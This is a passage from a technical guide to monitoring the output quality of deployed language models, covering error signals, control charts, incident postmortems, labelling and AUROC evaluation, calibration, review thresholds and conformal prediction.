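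| Repetition | Count repeated phrases, or see how far the text compresses | A model stuck in a loop | Tables, code, legal wording |
| Truncation | Read the stop reason that the provider returns; look for unclosed brackets | A length limit set too low; a broken connection | A list that ends without a full stop |
| Unusual length | Compare with past answers to the same kind of request | An empty reply, lost context, rambling | An unusually simple or broad question |
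| Broken format | Run a parser, or check the fields against a schema | A changed prompt or model; corrupted tokens | A schema that is out of date |
| Citations or identifiers that don't exist | Look up each case number, article or product code | Invented details | A new item missing from the database |

Unlike the others, the last check compares the answer with real-world records. If the database is complete, a failed lookup is strong evidence of an error. A successful lookup shows only that the item exists, so an answer can still cite a real court case that doesn't support its claim.

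Some faults are visible only when answers are compared. If a system replies "All images are copyrighted" to many different questions, counting repeated answers would flag the fault. Checks on format or language would miss it because the sentence is normal, grammatical English.

Length has the best evidence as a predictor of errors. Agnimo and colleagues found that no uncertainty method outperformed the number of tokens, which had an AUROC of 0.75, on the document-based answers of Llama 2 13B. In the shortest fifth of the answers, 27% contained an unsupported statement, compared with 85% in the longest fifth. But among answers of similar length, the number of tokens was little better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57. Longer answers have more places for an error, so flagging them finds many flawed answers, but it doesn't show that any given sentence in them is less reliable.

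Odd wording may also be a sign that a model is failing. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) covers a report by Vals that found that models swear when they are stuck, mostly in their working notes. An operator who can read those notes could easily count the swear words, but a customer who receives only the final answer would probably see few of them.

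### Control charts for the whole stream

Ordinary software monitoring tracks response times, error codes and processor load. Sisodia (2026), in *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems*, points out that these measures are not enough for a language model, which can return fluent false answers or drop some requests while the standard health checks pass. The operator therefore also has to track properties of the answers.

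| Statistic | A rise may mean | A fall may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | A stricter filter, or more borderline requests | Safety instructions missing from the prompt |
| Answer length | Loops, or an ignored length limit | Truncation or lost context |
| Mean token probability | Easier questions, or loops, which the model finds easy to predict | Unfamiliar questions, or faulty token selection |
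| User corrections (complaints, edits, repeated questions) | More errors, or a more prominent feedback button | Fewer errors, or broken logging |

A control chart plots such a statistic at regular intervals and raises an alarm when it leaves a band around its normal value. For a rate with a normal value of $p$, measured on $n$ answers at a time, the usual band is three standard errors wide on each side:

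$$p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an average, such as length, the standard error is $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation between answers.

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers an hour and normally refuses 4% of requests. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.04 \times 0.96 / 1000}$, or about 0.62 percentage points, so limits set three standard errors from the normal rate are about 2.1% and 5.9%. A refusal rate of 7% in one hour is nearly five standard errors above normal and raises an alarm. With only 50 answers an hour, the upper limit would be 12.3%, and a 7% rate would not raise an alarm.

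Even when nothing is wrong, a reading falls outside the limits about 0.27% of the time, assuming a normal distribution and independent readings. One chart checked hourly therefore gives a false alarm about once every 15 days. Fifty charts give 1,200 readings a day and about three false alarms. Widening the limits to 3.5 standard errors cuts false alarms to about one every two days and raises the upper limit for refusals only to 6.2%.

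Real readings aren't independent. One user may send the same refused request ten times, which makes hourly rates vary more than the formula allows. Traffic at night may also differ from traffic at noon. An operator can count each user once and compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks. Charts of related statistics tend to cross their limits together, so false alarms come in clusters. After a planned change of model or prompt, the operator needs a new baseline.

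Three-sigma limits are slow to catch small changes. If the refusal rate rises to 5% and stays there, each hour has only about an 11% chance of crossing the limit, so the alarm takes nine hours on average. A cumulative sum chart adds up small excesses instead. With $x_t$ as the refusal rate in hour $t$, in per cent, the operator could calculate

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 4.5)$$

and raise an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds 2.5. At the normal 4%, the sum keeps falling back to zero. At 5%, it grows by about half a point an hour and raises an alarm after about six hours on average, and this chart gives fewer false alarms than the three-sigma limit.

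### Changes in shape and in the mix of requests

An average can stay the same while the answers behind it change. Suppose that 10% of answers are normally short, 80% medium and 10% long, and that the shares become 25%, 50% and 25%. The mean length may not move at all. Drift measures compare the whole distribution with its normal form. A common one is the population stability index:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_b (q_b - p_b) \ln \frac{q_b}{p_b}$$

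Here $p_b$ is the normal share of answers in group $b$ and $q_b$ is the current share. The index is 0.42 in the example. As a rule of thumb, values above 0.25 indicate a large shift, but small samples produce high values by chance. With ten groups and only 100 current answers, the index averages about 0.09 when nothing has changed. The same formula works for topics, languages or the relative distance of incoming requests.

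A change in the stream may mean that users are asking different things, not that the model has become worse. Suppose 90% of requests are routine and 10% are medical, and the model refuses 2% of the routine ones and 22% of the medical ones, which gives the overall refusal rate of 4%. If the medical share doubles to 20%, the overall rate rises to 6% and crosses the limit, although the model treats each kind of request as before. Separate charts of the refusal rate for each kind would stay flat.

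Another way to separate the two causes is to send the system a fixed set of test questions every hour. If the answers to these get worse too, the users' questions can't be the reason.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. None of them came from a change to the model itself. The last column lists indicators that could plausibly have shown each fault.

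| Fault | Began | Fixed or rolled back | Symptoms | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | 4 September | Worse answers, with no single visible mark | User corrections or test questions, charted by server |
| A wrong setting gave high probability to tokens that didn't fit | 25 August | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; obvious syntax errors in code | Script check; code parser |
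| A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | The same prompt could work once and fail the next time | Repeated test questions; share of tokens that weren't the top candidate |

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers didn't at first connect them with a routine change that day in how requests were distributed across servers. That change had sent many more requests to the wrong servers,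 with 16% of Sonnet 4 requests misrouted in the worst hour.

At first, the routing fault affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, which would have been nearly invisible in an overall chart. Suppose users normally correct 5% of answers and the fault doubled this to 10% for the affected requests. The overall rate would rise to 5.04%, and each reading would need about 2.7 million answers for that rise to reach three standard errors. If the fault affected 16% of requests, about 6,700 answers would be enough. A chart of the affected requests alone would need about 170. Charts split by server, region and software version are therefore much more sensitive to this kind of fault, although each extra chart adds false alarms.

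The corrupted characters should have been much easier to catch. If one English answer in 10,000 normally contains an unexpected script, about ten in 100,000 will. A fault that affects one more answer in 1,000 raises that count to about 110, far above the limit of about 19. Monitoring mean token probability could easily have missed the fault, because the misplaced tokens had high probabilities. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its release process, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

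In an earlier notice, which Willison quotes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Anthropic said the problems with Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours and included malformed responses and trouble with tool calls. A check on output format might have flagged both.

### Nonsense from ChatGPT in 2024

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began giving some users strings of words that made no sense. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an optimisation had introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses its next token, and certain configurations of graphics processors produced incorrect results. Users posted screenshots, and at 11:40 p.m. UTC OpenAI issued its first notice, saying it was investigating reports. It had identified the problem by 11:47. According to OpenAI's status page, ChatGPT was back to normal at 7:14 the next morning, about seven and a half hours after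 the first notice, but the time Gizmodo reported would make the gap about sixteen and a half hours. OpenAI didn't say what time the bug went live, so the delay before anyone noticed is unknown.

Anomaly scores work well for this kind of fault because gibberish differs from normal answers in almost every respect. A small second model scoring the answers would have assigned low probabilities to much of the text, and operators charting its average score could have noticed the fault without waiting for complaints.

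### Product changes that made Claude Code worse in 2026

More recent faults at Anthropic were harder to see in the text. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's programming assistant in March and April 2026 to three changes in the product around the model. As in 2025, the complaints were at first hard to tell from normal variation, and internal tests didn't initially reproduce the problems.

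One change, released on 26 March, was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive until the fix on 10 April. The bug also forced the system to reprocess text it would normally have cached, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. Tracking how often requests used cached text might therefore have pointed to the bug, even though that rate doesn't measure answer quality.

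In another change, on 16 April, Anthropic instructed the model to keep its final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. On a chart of answer length, the values would probably have fallen below the lower limit within hours of the release. But the change was meant to shorten answers, so the engineers would have had little reason to treat the alarm as a sign of a fault.

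## Testing a signal on labelled answers from your own system

To find out how well a signal works on a particular system, an operator has to compare the signal's scores with right-or-wrong labels on that system's answers. Published results come from other models and other questions, and sometimes rely on poor labels, so they mainly help operators choose which signals to try. The test has six steps.

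1. Write down what counts as an error, with examples of borderline cases.
2. Draw a random sample of real answers. For each, save the request, any supplied documents and the signal's value at the time.
3. Label the answers without looking at the signal.
4. Set part of the labelled sample aside for a final test.
5. Use the rest to compare and adjust signals, and calculate an interval for each AUROC, the measure of how well a signal ranks right answers above wrong ones.
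6. Run the chosen signal once on the part set aside, and report that result.

### What counts as an error

Studies of "hallucination" differ in which answers they count as errors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which retested several published signals, counted a refusal as a hallucination. Agnimo and colleagues left refusals out of their test on short factual questions, which removed 233 of Llama 2 7B's 2,000 replies. A signal that is good at spotting refusals would score higher when refusals count as hallucinations than when they are left out.

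Agnimo and colleagues also scored long answers by the harmonic mean of two measures, the share of claims that Wikipedia supported and the number of supported claims relative to a quota of 32. They counted any answer below 0.5 as an error, so an answer with ten claims, all supported, is an error because it scores 0.48. This rule may suit a test of how much a model knows, but an operator who wants to catch false statements would need a different one.

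Labellers should judge truth and support separately, because an answer can be true but unsupported, or supported but false. They also need a "can't tell" option. The operator should report how often they use it, since dropping the hard cases makes any signal look better.

### Sampling the answers that nobody flagged

Many teams already review the answers that a signal flags. Test data made from those reviews contains no information about the errors that the signal missed.

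Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, the signal flags 100, and reviewers find that 60 of these are wrong. This doesn't show how many of the other 900 answers are wrong. To estimate that, the reviewers label a random 200 of the 900 and find nine errors, or 4.5%. That suggests the signal missed about 40 errors, so it caught roughly 60 of 100 errors. Because this estimate is based on only nine errors, it is imprecise. The 95% interval is about 19 to 75 missed errors, which means the signal caught between 44% and 76% of all errors.

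When errors are rare, an operator can save work by labelling every flagged answer and only a random sample of the rest, but then has to correct for the uneven sampling. Each of the 200 unflagged answers labelled in the example represents 4.5 unflagged answers, so the operator has to give it a weight of 4.5 when calculating the AUROC. User complaints can't replace the random sample, because users complain only about the errors they notice.

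The sample should cover several weeks and include every kind of request, in the proportions the system receives them. Test questions that the team writes help catch sudden faults, but they tend to leave out requests that nobody on the team thought of.

### How many labelled errors are enough

The precision of an AUROC depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, which is usually the wrong answers. Hanley and McNeil published a standard approximation in 1982. If $A$ is the AUROC, and $n_W$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of wrong and right answers, the standard error is given by

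$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_W-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A} - A^2\right) + (n_R-1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A} - A^2\right)}{n_W\, n_R}$$

and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way. For a signal with an AUROC of 0.80, on a system that gets 10% of its answers wrong, the formula gives:

| Labelled answers | Errors among them | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.63 to 0.97 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.72 to 0.88 |
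| 1,000 | 100 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.76 to 0.84 |

A labelled sample with ten errors is barely enough to show that the signal works at all. Fifty errors are enough to tell a useful signal from a useless one, and about 100 are a reasonable target if someone will rely on the estimate. If only 2% of answers are wrong, a simple random sample needs about 5,000 labels to contain 100 errors, so it becomes worth labelling a larger share of the flagged answers.

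A large sample doesn't help much if nearly all the answers in it are right or nearly all are wrong. In one of Agnimo and colleagues' tests, a model was supposed to refuse questions about things that don't exist. Llama 2 7B failed on 1,928 of 2,000, which left 72 right answers, and the standard deviation of a typical AUROC was about 0.04. It was about 0.01 for the same model's document-based answers, of which 1,207 out of 1,959 were wrong.

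Bootstrapping gives a confidence interval for the AUROC without a formula. A program draws as many answers as the sample contains, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the AUROC and repeats the process 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If one conversation supplies several answers, the program should draw whole conversations, because errors in the same conversation tend to occur together. To compare two signals, it should calculate the difference between their AUROCs on each redrawn sample. This is more sensitive than checking whether two separate intervals overlap.

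None of these intervals accounts for choosing the best of many signals. With 50 errors among 500 answers, a worthless signal has an expected AUROC of 0.50 and a standard error of 0.043. The best of 20 unrelated worthless signals would score about 0.58 on average. The final test set guards against this as long as the operator uses it only once. If it comes from later weeks than the rest of the data, it also shows whether the signal still works as traffic changes.

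### Labels based on shared words

Researchers often avoid the cost of human labelling by automatically comparing each answer with a reference answer. A popular method, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. It calculates what fraction of each text this series makes up, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two fractions. Studies commonly count an answer as right if it scores at least 0.3.

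This works poorly when the answer is a full sentence. If the reference is "1912", the reply "It opened in 1912" scores 0.40 and passes, but "The old stone bridge over the river opened in 1912" scores 0.18 and counts as wrong. A false reply can also pass. If the reference is "It opened in 1912", the reply "It opened in 1913" scores 0.75.

*The Illusion of Progress* measured how much these labels distort the results. It tested signals on answers from two small open models, first with ROUGE-L labels and then with labels from GPT-4o mini, which judged whether each answer was correct in meaning. The table gives AUROC on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

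| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B, shared words | Llama 3.1 8B, judge | Mistral 7B, shared words | Mistral 7B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| EigenScore | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The score for perplexity on Mistral fell the most, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but it divides the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is about 31%.

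The labels also changed which signal performed best. On both models, EigenScore, which measures how widely the activations of repeated answers spread, was the best of the three with ROUGE-L labels, while semantic entropy was the best with the judge's labels. Bad labels can also make a good signal look worse than it is. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy's score for Llama rose from 0.77 with ROUGE-L labels to 0.83 with the judge's.

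Length explains much of the inflation. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3 on ROUGE-L whether or not they were right, so any signal that rises with length agrees with the labels. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no new claims, raised AUROC against ROUGE-L labels on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

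The paper compared ROUGE-L and four other automatic measures with the judge's labels. ROUGE-L had the highest AUROC on both models, above more elaborate measures such as BERTScore, which uses embeddings instead of exact words.

### Labels from a model judge

A model judge can label thousands of answers cheaply, but it makes mistakes. Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers for *The Illusion of Progress*, and the published rates imply that 70 were wrong. The judge marked 91 as wrong, including 24 of the 130 right ones, while ROUGE-L marked 167 as wrong, including 100 of the right ones. Each missed three of the 70 wrong answers. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these rates don't apply to ordinary answers.

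Live traffic is also harder to judge than a benchmark because it comes without reference answers, so the judge needs the relevant documents or a search tool.

An operator can measure a judge's mistakes by having people check a random part of its labels. Suppose the judge labels 2,000 answers and marks 300 as wrong. People check 100 of those 300 and agree on 60. They also check 200 of the 1,700 that the judge marked as right, and find six errors. The estimated number of wrong answers is then

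$$300 \times 0.60 + 1700 \times 0.03 = 231$$

or 11.6% of the total, compared with the judge's 15%. The judge misses about 51 of the 231. It is important to check both groups, since checking only the answers marked as wrong would hide these misses, just as with the signal itself.

The mistakes also affect the AUROC. Let $a$ be the share of real errors among the answers that the judge marked as wrong, and $b$ the share among those it marked as right. If the judge's mistakes have nothing to do with the signal, the AUROC calculated from its labels is

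$$A_{\text{judge}} = 0.5 + (a - b)(A - 0.5)$$

Here $a$ is 0.60 and $b$ is 0.03, so a signal with a true AUROC of 0.85 would appear to have only 0.70. The operator can reverse the formula to recover the true AUROC.

That correction fails when the judge's mistakes are related to the signal, as they often will be. If the judge shares a misconception with the model, it will approve false answers that the model gives with high confidence. Those answers are then counted as correct, and the signal's AUROC comes out too high. A judge that tends to mark long answers wrong would similarly inflate the AUROC of any signal that rises with length. In these cases the operator should calculate the AUROC from the human labels alone, weighting each checked answer by the number of answers it represents.

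Agreement between two model judges is weaker evidence that labels are right than it seems, because models share many errors. In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, Ansari and Agrahari (2026) had one model label whether retrieved documents supported an answer and another check the labels. The two agreed on 94% of the labels in one set and 99.8% in another, so the labels were consistent, but they could still be wrong. A second judge can still help test whether a conclusion depends on the choice of judge. When Agnimo and colleagues replaced a Llama judge with a Qwen one, the new judge found fewer hallucinations in long answers, but the comparison of signals hardly changed.

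### Answer length as a confounder

Answer length can distort a test even when every label is right. In the document-based test by Agnimo and colleagues, Llama 2 13B's error rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of answers to 85% in the longest, but length did little to predict errors within each fifth. A signal that only rises with length would therefore look good overall but be nearly useless for choosing between two answers of similar length.

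Length alone is a strong competitor on short questions too. With the judge's labels and example answers in the prompt, *The Illusion of Progress* gives these average AUROCs over three question sets:

| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Average length of several sampled answers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| EigenScore | 0.75 | 0.69 |
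| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Semantic entropy requires extra samples, but it beat a simple token count by only 0.04 on Mistral. Operators should always include length as a baseline so that they don't spend extra compute on a signal that does the same job. They can also use length to decide which answers to check first.

The simplest way to remove the effect of length is to group answers of similar length, calculate the AUROC in each group and average the results. When Agnimo and colleagues did this, sequence probability still had an AUROC of at least 0.64 in all five groups of Mistral's answers. For both Llama models, it was near chance or worse. The signal was therefore detecting something beyond length in Mistral's answers, but apparently not in the Llama models' answers.

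Ansari and Agrahari removed the effect of answer length in advance. They had four models of about 4 to 14 billion parameters answer questions from two datasets using retrieved passages. To get wrong answers, they prompted the model to make one small unsupported change, such as a different name or date. They then matched supported and unsupported answers by word count. After matching, length alone scored between 0.50 and 0.53, while perplexity scored between 0.81 and 0.91.

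The result didn't carry over to other data. On 875 answers from RAGTruth, a collection with unsupported statements marked by people, perplexity averaged 0.58. A score that also used other token probabilities and the distance between the answer and the documents averaged 0.64. Several things changed at once, so the cause of the fall is unclear. The RAGTruth errors arose naturally, whereas the planted ones contradicted or went beyond documents the model could see, which probably made them easy to detect. The models that scored the RAGTruth answers also hadn't written them.

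Perplexity's AUROC depended heavily on how many passages the system retrieved. With two passages, it was above 0.75 for both Gemma 3 4B on one question set and Qwen2.5 14B on the other. With only one, it fell to 0.285 for Gemma and 0.200 for Qwen. Unsupported answers then tended to have lower perplexity than supported ones, perhaps because the models were answering from memory. Only seven of the 100 Qwen answers in the one-passage test were supported, so the interval around 0.200 is wide (0.07 to 0.40), but all of it is below the 0.5 expected by chance. An operator who changes the number of retrieved passages therefore has to repeat the test.

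### Why a league table can't choose the signal

Ou and colleagues ran one of the broadest comparisons, testing 21 methods on trivia (TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval). The models answered either directly or after writing out their reasoning. Deg and EigV, which measure agreement between sampled answers, had the best overall ranks in both settings, but the individual results were much less consistent. The table gives AUROC for Qwen3-4B. BSDetector combines agreement between samples with the model's own assessment of its answer.

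| Signal | Trivia, direct | Trivia, reasoning | Mathematics, direct | Mathematics, reasoning | Code, direct | Code, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Deg | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| BSDetector | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.45 |

Sequence probability was the best of these four signals on trivia when the model answered directly, and the worst when it reasoned first. BSDetector was the best on mathematics with reasoning and the worst without it. On code, Deg did no better than guessing in either format. The code benchmark, HumanEval, has only 164 problems, and its standard deviations are 0.04 to 0.05, so small differences in the last two columns mean little. The format can matter more than the choice of signal. For the smaller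 Qwen3-1.7B, Deg's AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.46 to 0.88 when the model wrote out its reasoning.

The overall ranks average seven measures. Three of these, including the expected calibration error (ECE), depend on the scale of the scores, which an operator can correct afterwards. The ranks also cover only the Qwen and Llama models, which had 1 to 4 billion parameters. On DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest model in the study, Deg and EigV scored just 0.57 on trivia.

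Agnimo and colleagues measured how well rankings of signals transfer between models and tasks, using Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical rankings. When they kept the task and changed the model, τ averaged between 0.30 and 0.71, depending on the task. When they kept the model and changed the task, it averaged only 0.09 to 0.13. For Mistral 7B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.74 on short factual questions but 0.32 on document-based answers, where higher entropy went with fewer errors. An operator who chose it for the second task because of the first result would have tended to flag correct answers rather than errors.

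### Recalibrating the scores

Once a signal ranks answers well enough, the labelled sample can also turn its raw scores into usable probabilities. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, to the labelled answers:

$$p(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha s + \beta)}}$$

where $s$ is the raw score. Isotonic regression instead fits a series of steps that never go down as the score rises. It starts with the observed share of right answers at each score. Wherever a higher score has a lower share, it merges the two groups and gives both their average.

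Suppose a model states one of four confidence levels, and the operator has labelled 100 answers at each.

| Stated confidence | Share right | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 50% | 48% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 68% | 67.5% |
| 0.95 | 65% | 76% | 67.5% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 82% | 90% |

The fitted curve has $\alpha = 8.27$ and $\beta = -6.68$. The ECE, which measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, falls from 0.22 to 0.06 with Platt scaling and to 0 with isotonic regression. These results come from the same 400 answers used to fit both methods, so the operator needs other labelled answers to see how well either works. Isotonic regression follows the data more closely but also fits more of its noise. Platt scaling is usually safer with a few hundred labels, and isotonic regression becomes worth considering with a thousand or more.

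Neither method can move an answer above another that had a higher raw score. Platt scaling with a positive $\alpha$ keeps the order exactly, so the AUROC stays at 0.667. Isotonic regression can give the same value to answers with different raw scores. In the example, this raises the AUROC to 0.675 because the two merged groups were in the wrong order. If that order was due to chance, the gain will disappear on new answers.

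Ansari and Agrahari also found better calibration without better ranking. On their length-matched answers, the combined score ranked no better than perplexity, but its average ECE was 0.035, compared with 0.072 for perplexity after Platt scaling.

Fitting a separate curve for each kind of request can change the overall order of answers, because it adds information the raw score lacks. If answers scored 0.9 are right 95% of the time on billing questions and 60% on technical ones, separate curves will rank those technical answers below the billing ones. But each curve needs its own labelled errors, and every curve goes out of date when the model, the prompt or the difficulty of the questions changes.

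## Setting thresholds and deciding what happens to flagged answers

A threshold divides answers into those a system sends out and those it flags. How useful the flags are depends on the signal and on the base rate, the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose a system gives 100,000 answers a day, and a signal flags 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones.

| | Base rate 5% | Base rate 1% |
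|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 3,500 | 700 |
| Right answers flagged | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 27% | 6.6% |
| Wrong answers that pass | 1,500 | 300 |
| Error rate among unflagged answers | 1.7% | 0.34% |

At a base rate of 5%, the signal flags 13,000 answers a day, and nearly three quarters of them are right. If a person needs two minutes to check each one, reviewing them all takes 433 hours a day, or 54 people working eight-hour shifts. At a base rate of 1%, the number of flagged answers falls only to 10,600, because most of the flagged answers were already right, and 14 out of 15 flags are false alarms.

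Real base rates vary widely. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a pilot in which 11.5% of 356 AI-drafted clinical notes contained hallucinations. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts checked 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers and found 20 hallucinations, a rate of 1.7%. Research test sets often contain far more errors, which makes detectors look better. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), 34.9% of all answers and 80.8% of the flagged ones contained hallucinations. If the detector had the same detection and false-alarm rates on traffic where 5% of answers contained hallucinations, only about 29% of the flagged answers would contain them.

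### A threshold from costs

Suppose that reviewing an answer costs 2 dollars and an uncaught error costs 100 dollars. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being wrong, sending it out unchecked costs $100p$ dollars on average. Review is therefore worthwhile when $100p > 2$, which means when the chance of error exceeds 2%. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* traces such rules to Chow, who in 1970 weighed the loss from a wrong classification against the loss from declining to classify. *Odds Law* (2026) makes the same comparison for a system that can decline to answer, with the loss from abstaining in place of the cost of review.

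The 2% figure assumes that review always catches the error. If it catches only a share $h$, the rule becomes

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{review}}}{h \, c_{\text{error}}}$$

With $h = 0.5$, the threshold doubles to 4%. The rule also requires calibrated scores, and calibration is hard to check at such low probabilities because 1,000 labelled answers with a stated 2% chance of error should contain only about 20 errors.

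The choice of threshold should depend on how often answers near the threshold are wrong, rather than on the average error rate among all flagged answers. In the example, 27% of the flagged answers are wrong, but the least suspicious of them might be wrong only 1% of the time, and reviewing those would cost more than it saved.

If review catches every error it sees, the daily costs are:

| Policy | Base rate 5% | Base rate 1% |
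|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Review everything | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Review flagged answers | 176,000 | 51,200 |

The signal is worth more at the lower base rate, even though a larger share of its flags are false alarms. At that rate, using it cuts costs by nearly half compared with the next-best policy. At the 5% base rate, it saves only 12% compared with reviewing everything, because 1.7% of the unflagged answers are wrong. That error rate is almost high enough to justify reviewing them too.

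An operator often has a fixed number of reviewers, so the threshold depends on how many answers they can check. The operator can then use the cost calculation to decide whether to hire another reviewer. Different requests also need different thresholds, because a wrong opening time does much less harm than a wrong dose.

### The curve of error rate against coverage

Coverage is the share of answers that a system lets through. An operator can try every threshold on labelled answers and plot the error rate among accepted answers against coverage. At full coverage, the error rate is the base rate. As coverage falls, the error rate falls if the signal is useful and stays roughly flat if it is worthless. In the 5% example, the chosen threshold gives 87% coverage and an error rate of 1.7%.

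*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports measured points on such curves. For Qwen-7B's answers to the science questions of ARC-Challenge, average token probability left an error rate of 36.9% at 80% coverage. Asking the model to check its own answer lowered this to 27.1%. With errors limited to 10%, token probability allowed only 0.9% coverage, while the self-check allowed 46.3%. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the self-check did worse than summed log probabilities, with an error rate of 39.5% at 80% coverage compared with 37.5%.

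Some papers summarise the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. That area depends on the base rate as well as the signal, and it includes coverage levels that nobody would use. Comparing signals at the coverage the operator needs is more informative. The curve is also noisy at low coverage, since 1% of 1,000 labelled answers is only ten.

The curve leaves out what happens to the flagged answers. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, include them. If $c$ is the coverage, $a$ the share of accepted answers that are right and $h$ the share of reviewed cases that end up right, the reliability of the whole system is

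$$R = c\,a + (1 - c)\,h$$

One study tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, using each system's stated confidence to decide which audits went to a person. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. Reaching 76% accuracy required human review of 39.2% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 29.6% for Sonnet 5. GPT-5.4 therefore needed about a third more human work, a difference that a leaderboard based on accuracy alone would not show. The calculation assumed a success rate for the reviewers, so the operator still has to check that real reviewers achieve it.

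### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction is a way to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Suppose a model labels support messages, and the operator wants a set of labels for each message that includes the right one at least 90% of the time.

1. Collect $n$ messages with known labels, called the calibration set.
2. For each message, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right label. A high score means that the model gave the right label little probability.
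3. Sort the scores and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate. With 99 messages and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 90th smallest.
4. For a new message, keep every label whose score is no higher than that value. If the 90th score was 0.85, keep every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

A message that keeps one label can skip review, and one that keeps several can go to a person. The guarantee holds because, if the new message comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated, but the new case and the calibration cases must be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely.

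The guarantee is an average over all messages and doesn't apply separately to those with a single label. Suppose 500 of 1,000 messages keep one label, and 100 sets miss the right label. If all the misses are in the single-label group, 20% of the messages that skip review have the wrong label. An operator who needs to limit errors among accepted answers has to calibrate for that limit directly, then accept as many answers as it allows. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) treats this as the central calibration problem.

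Drift breaks the guarantee because new cases no longer resemble the calibration set. Even running the same model with different settings can break it. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, changed only the temperature and numerical precision of eight small models. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration. When the settings differed, the average fell to 63.9%, with a worst case of 50.8%. The largest failures came at low temperatures, probably because these push the probability of a model's second choice towards zero, so the old cut-off removes that choice even when it is right.

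In some mismatched settings, though, the label sets included the right answer more often than guaranteed. An operator who expects the settings to vary can calibrate under each one and use the most cautious threshold. This restores the guarantee but leaves more labels in each set, so more cases go to review.

### Removing doubtful claims from long answers

A long answer may be mostly right, so rejecting all of it would discard correct claims. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) adapted the conformal method to remove individual claims.

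1. A model splits each calibration answer into claims, and people label them.
2. A signal scores every claim. One of the better signals sampled five more answers and counted how many contained the claim.
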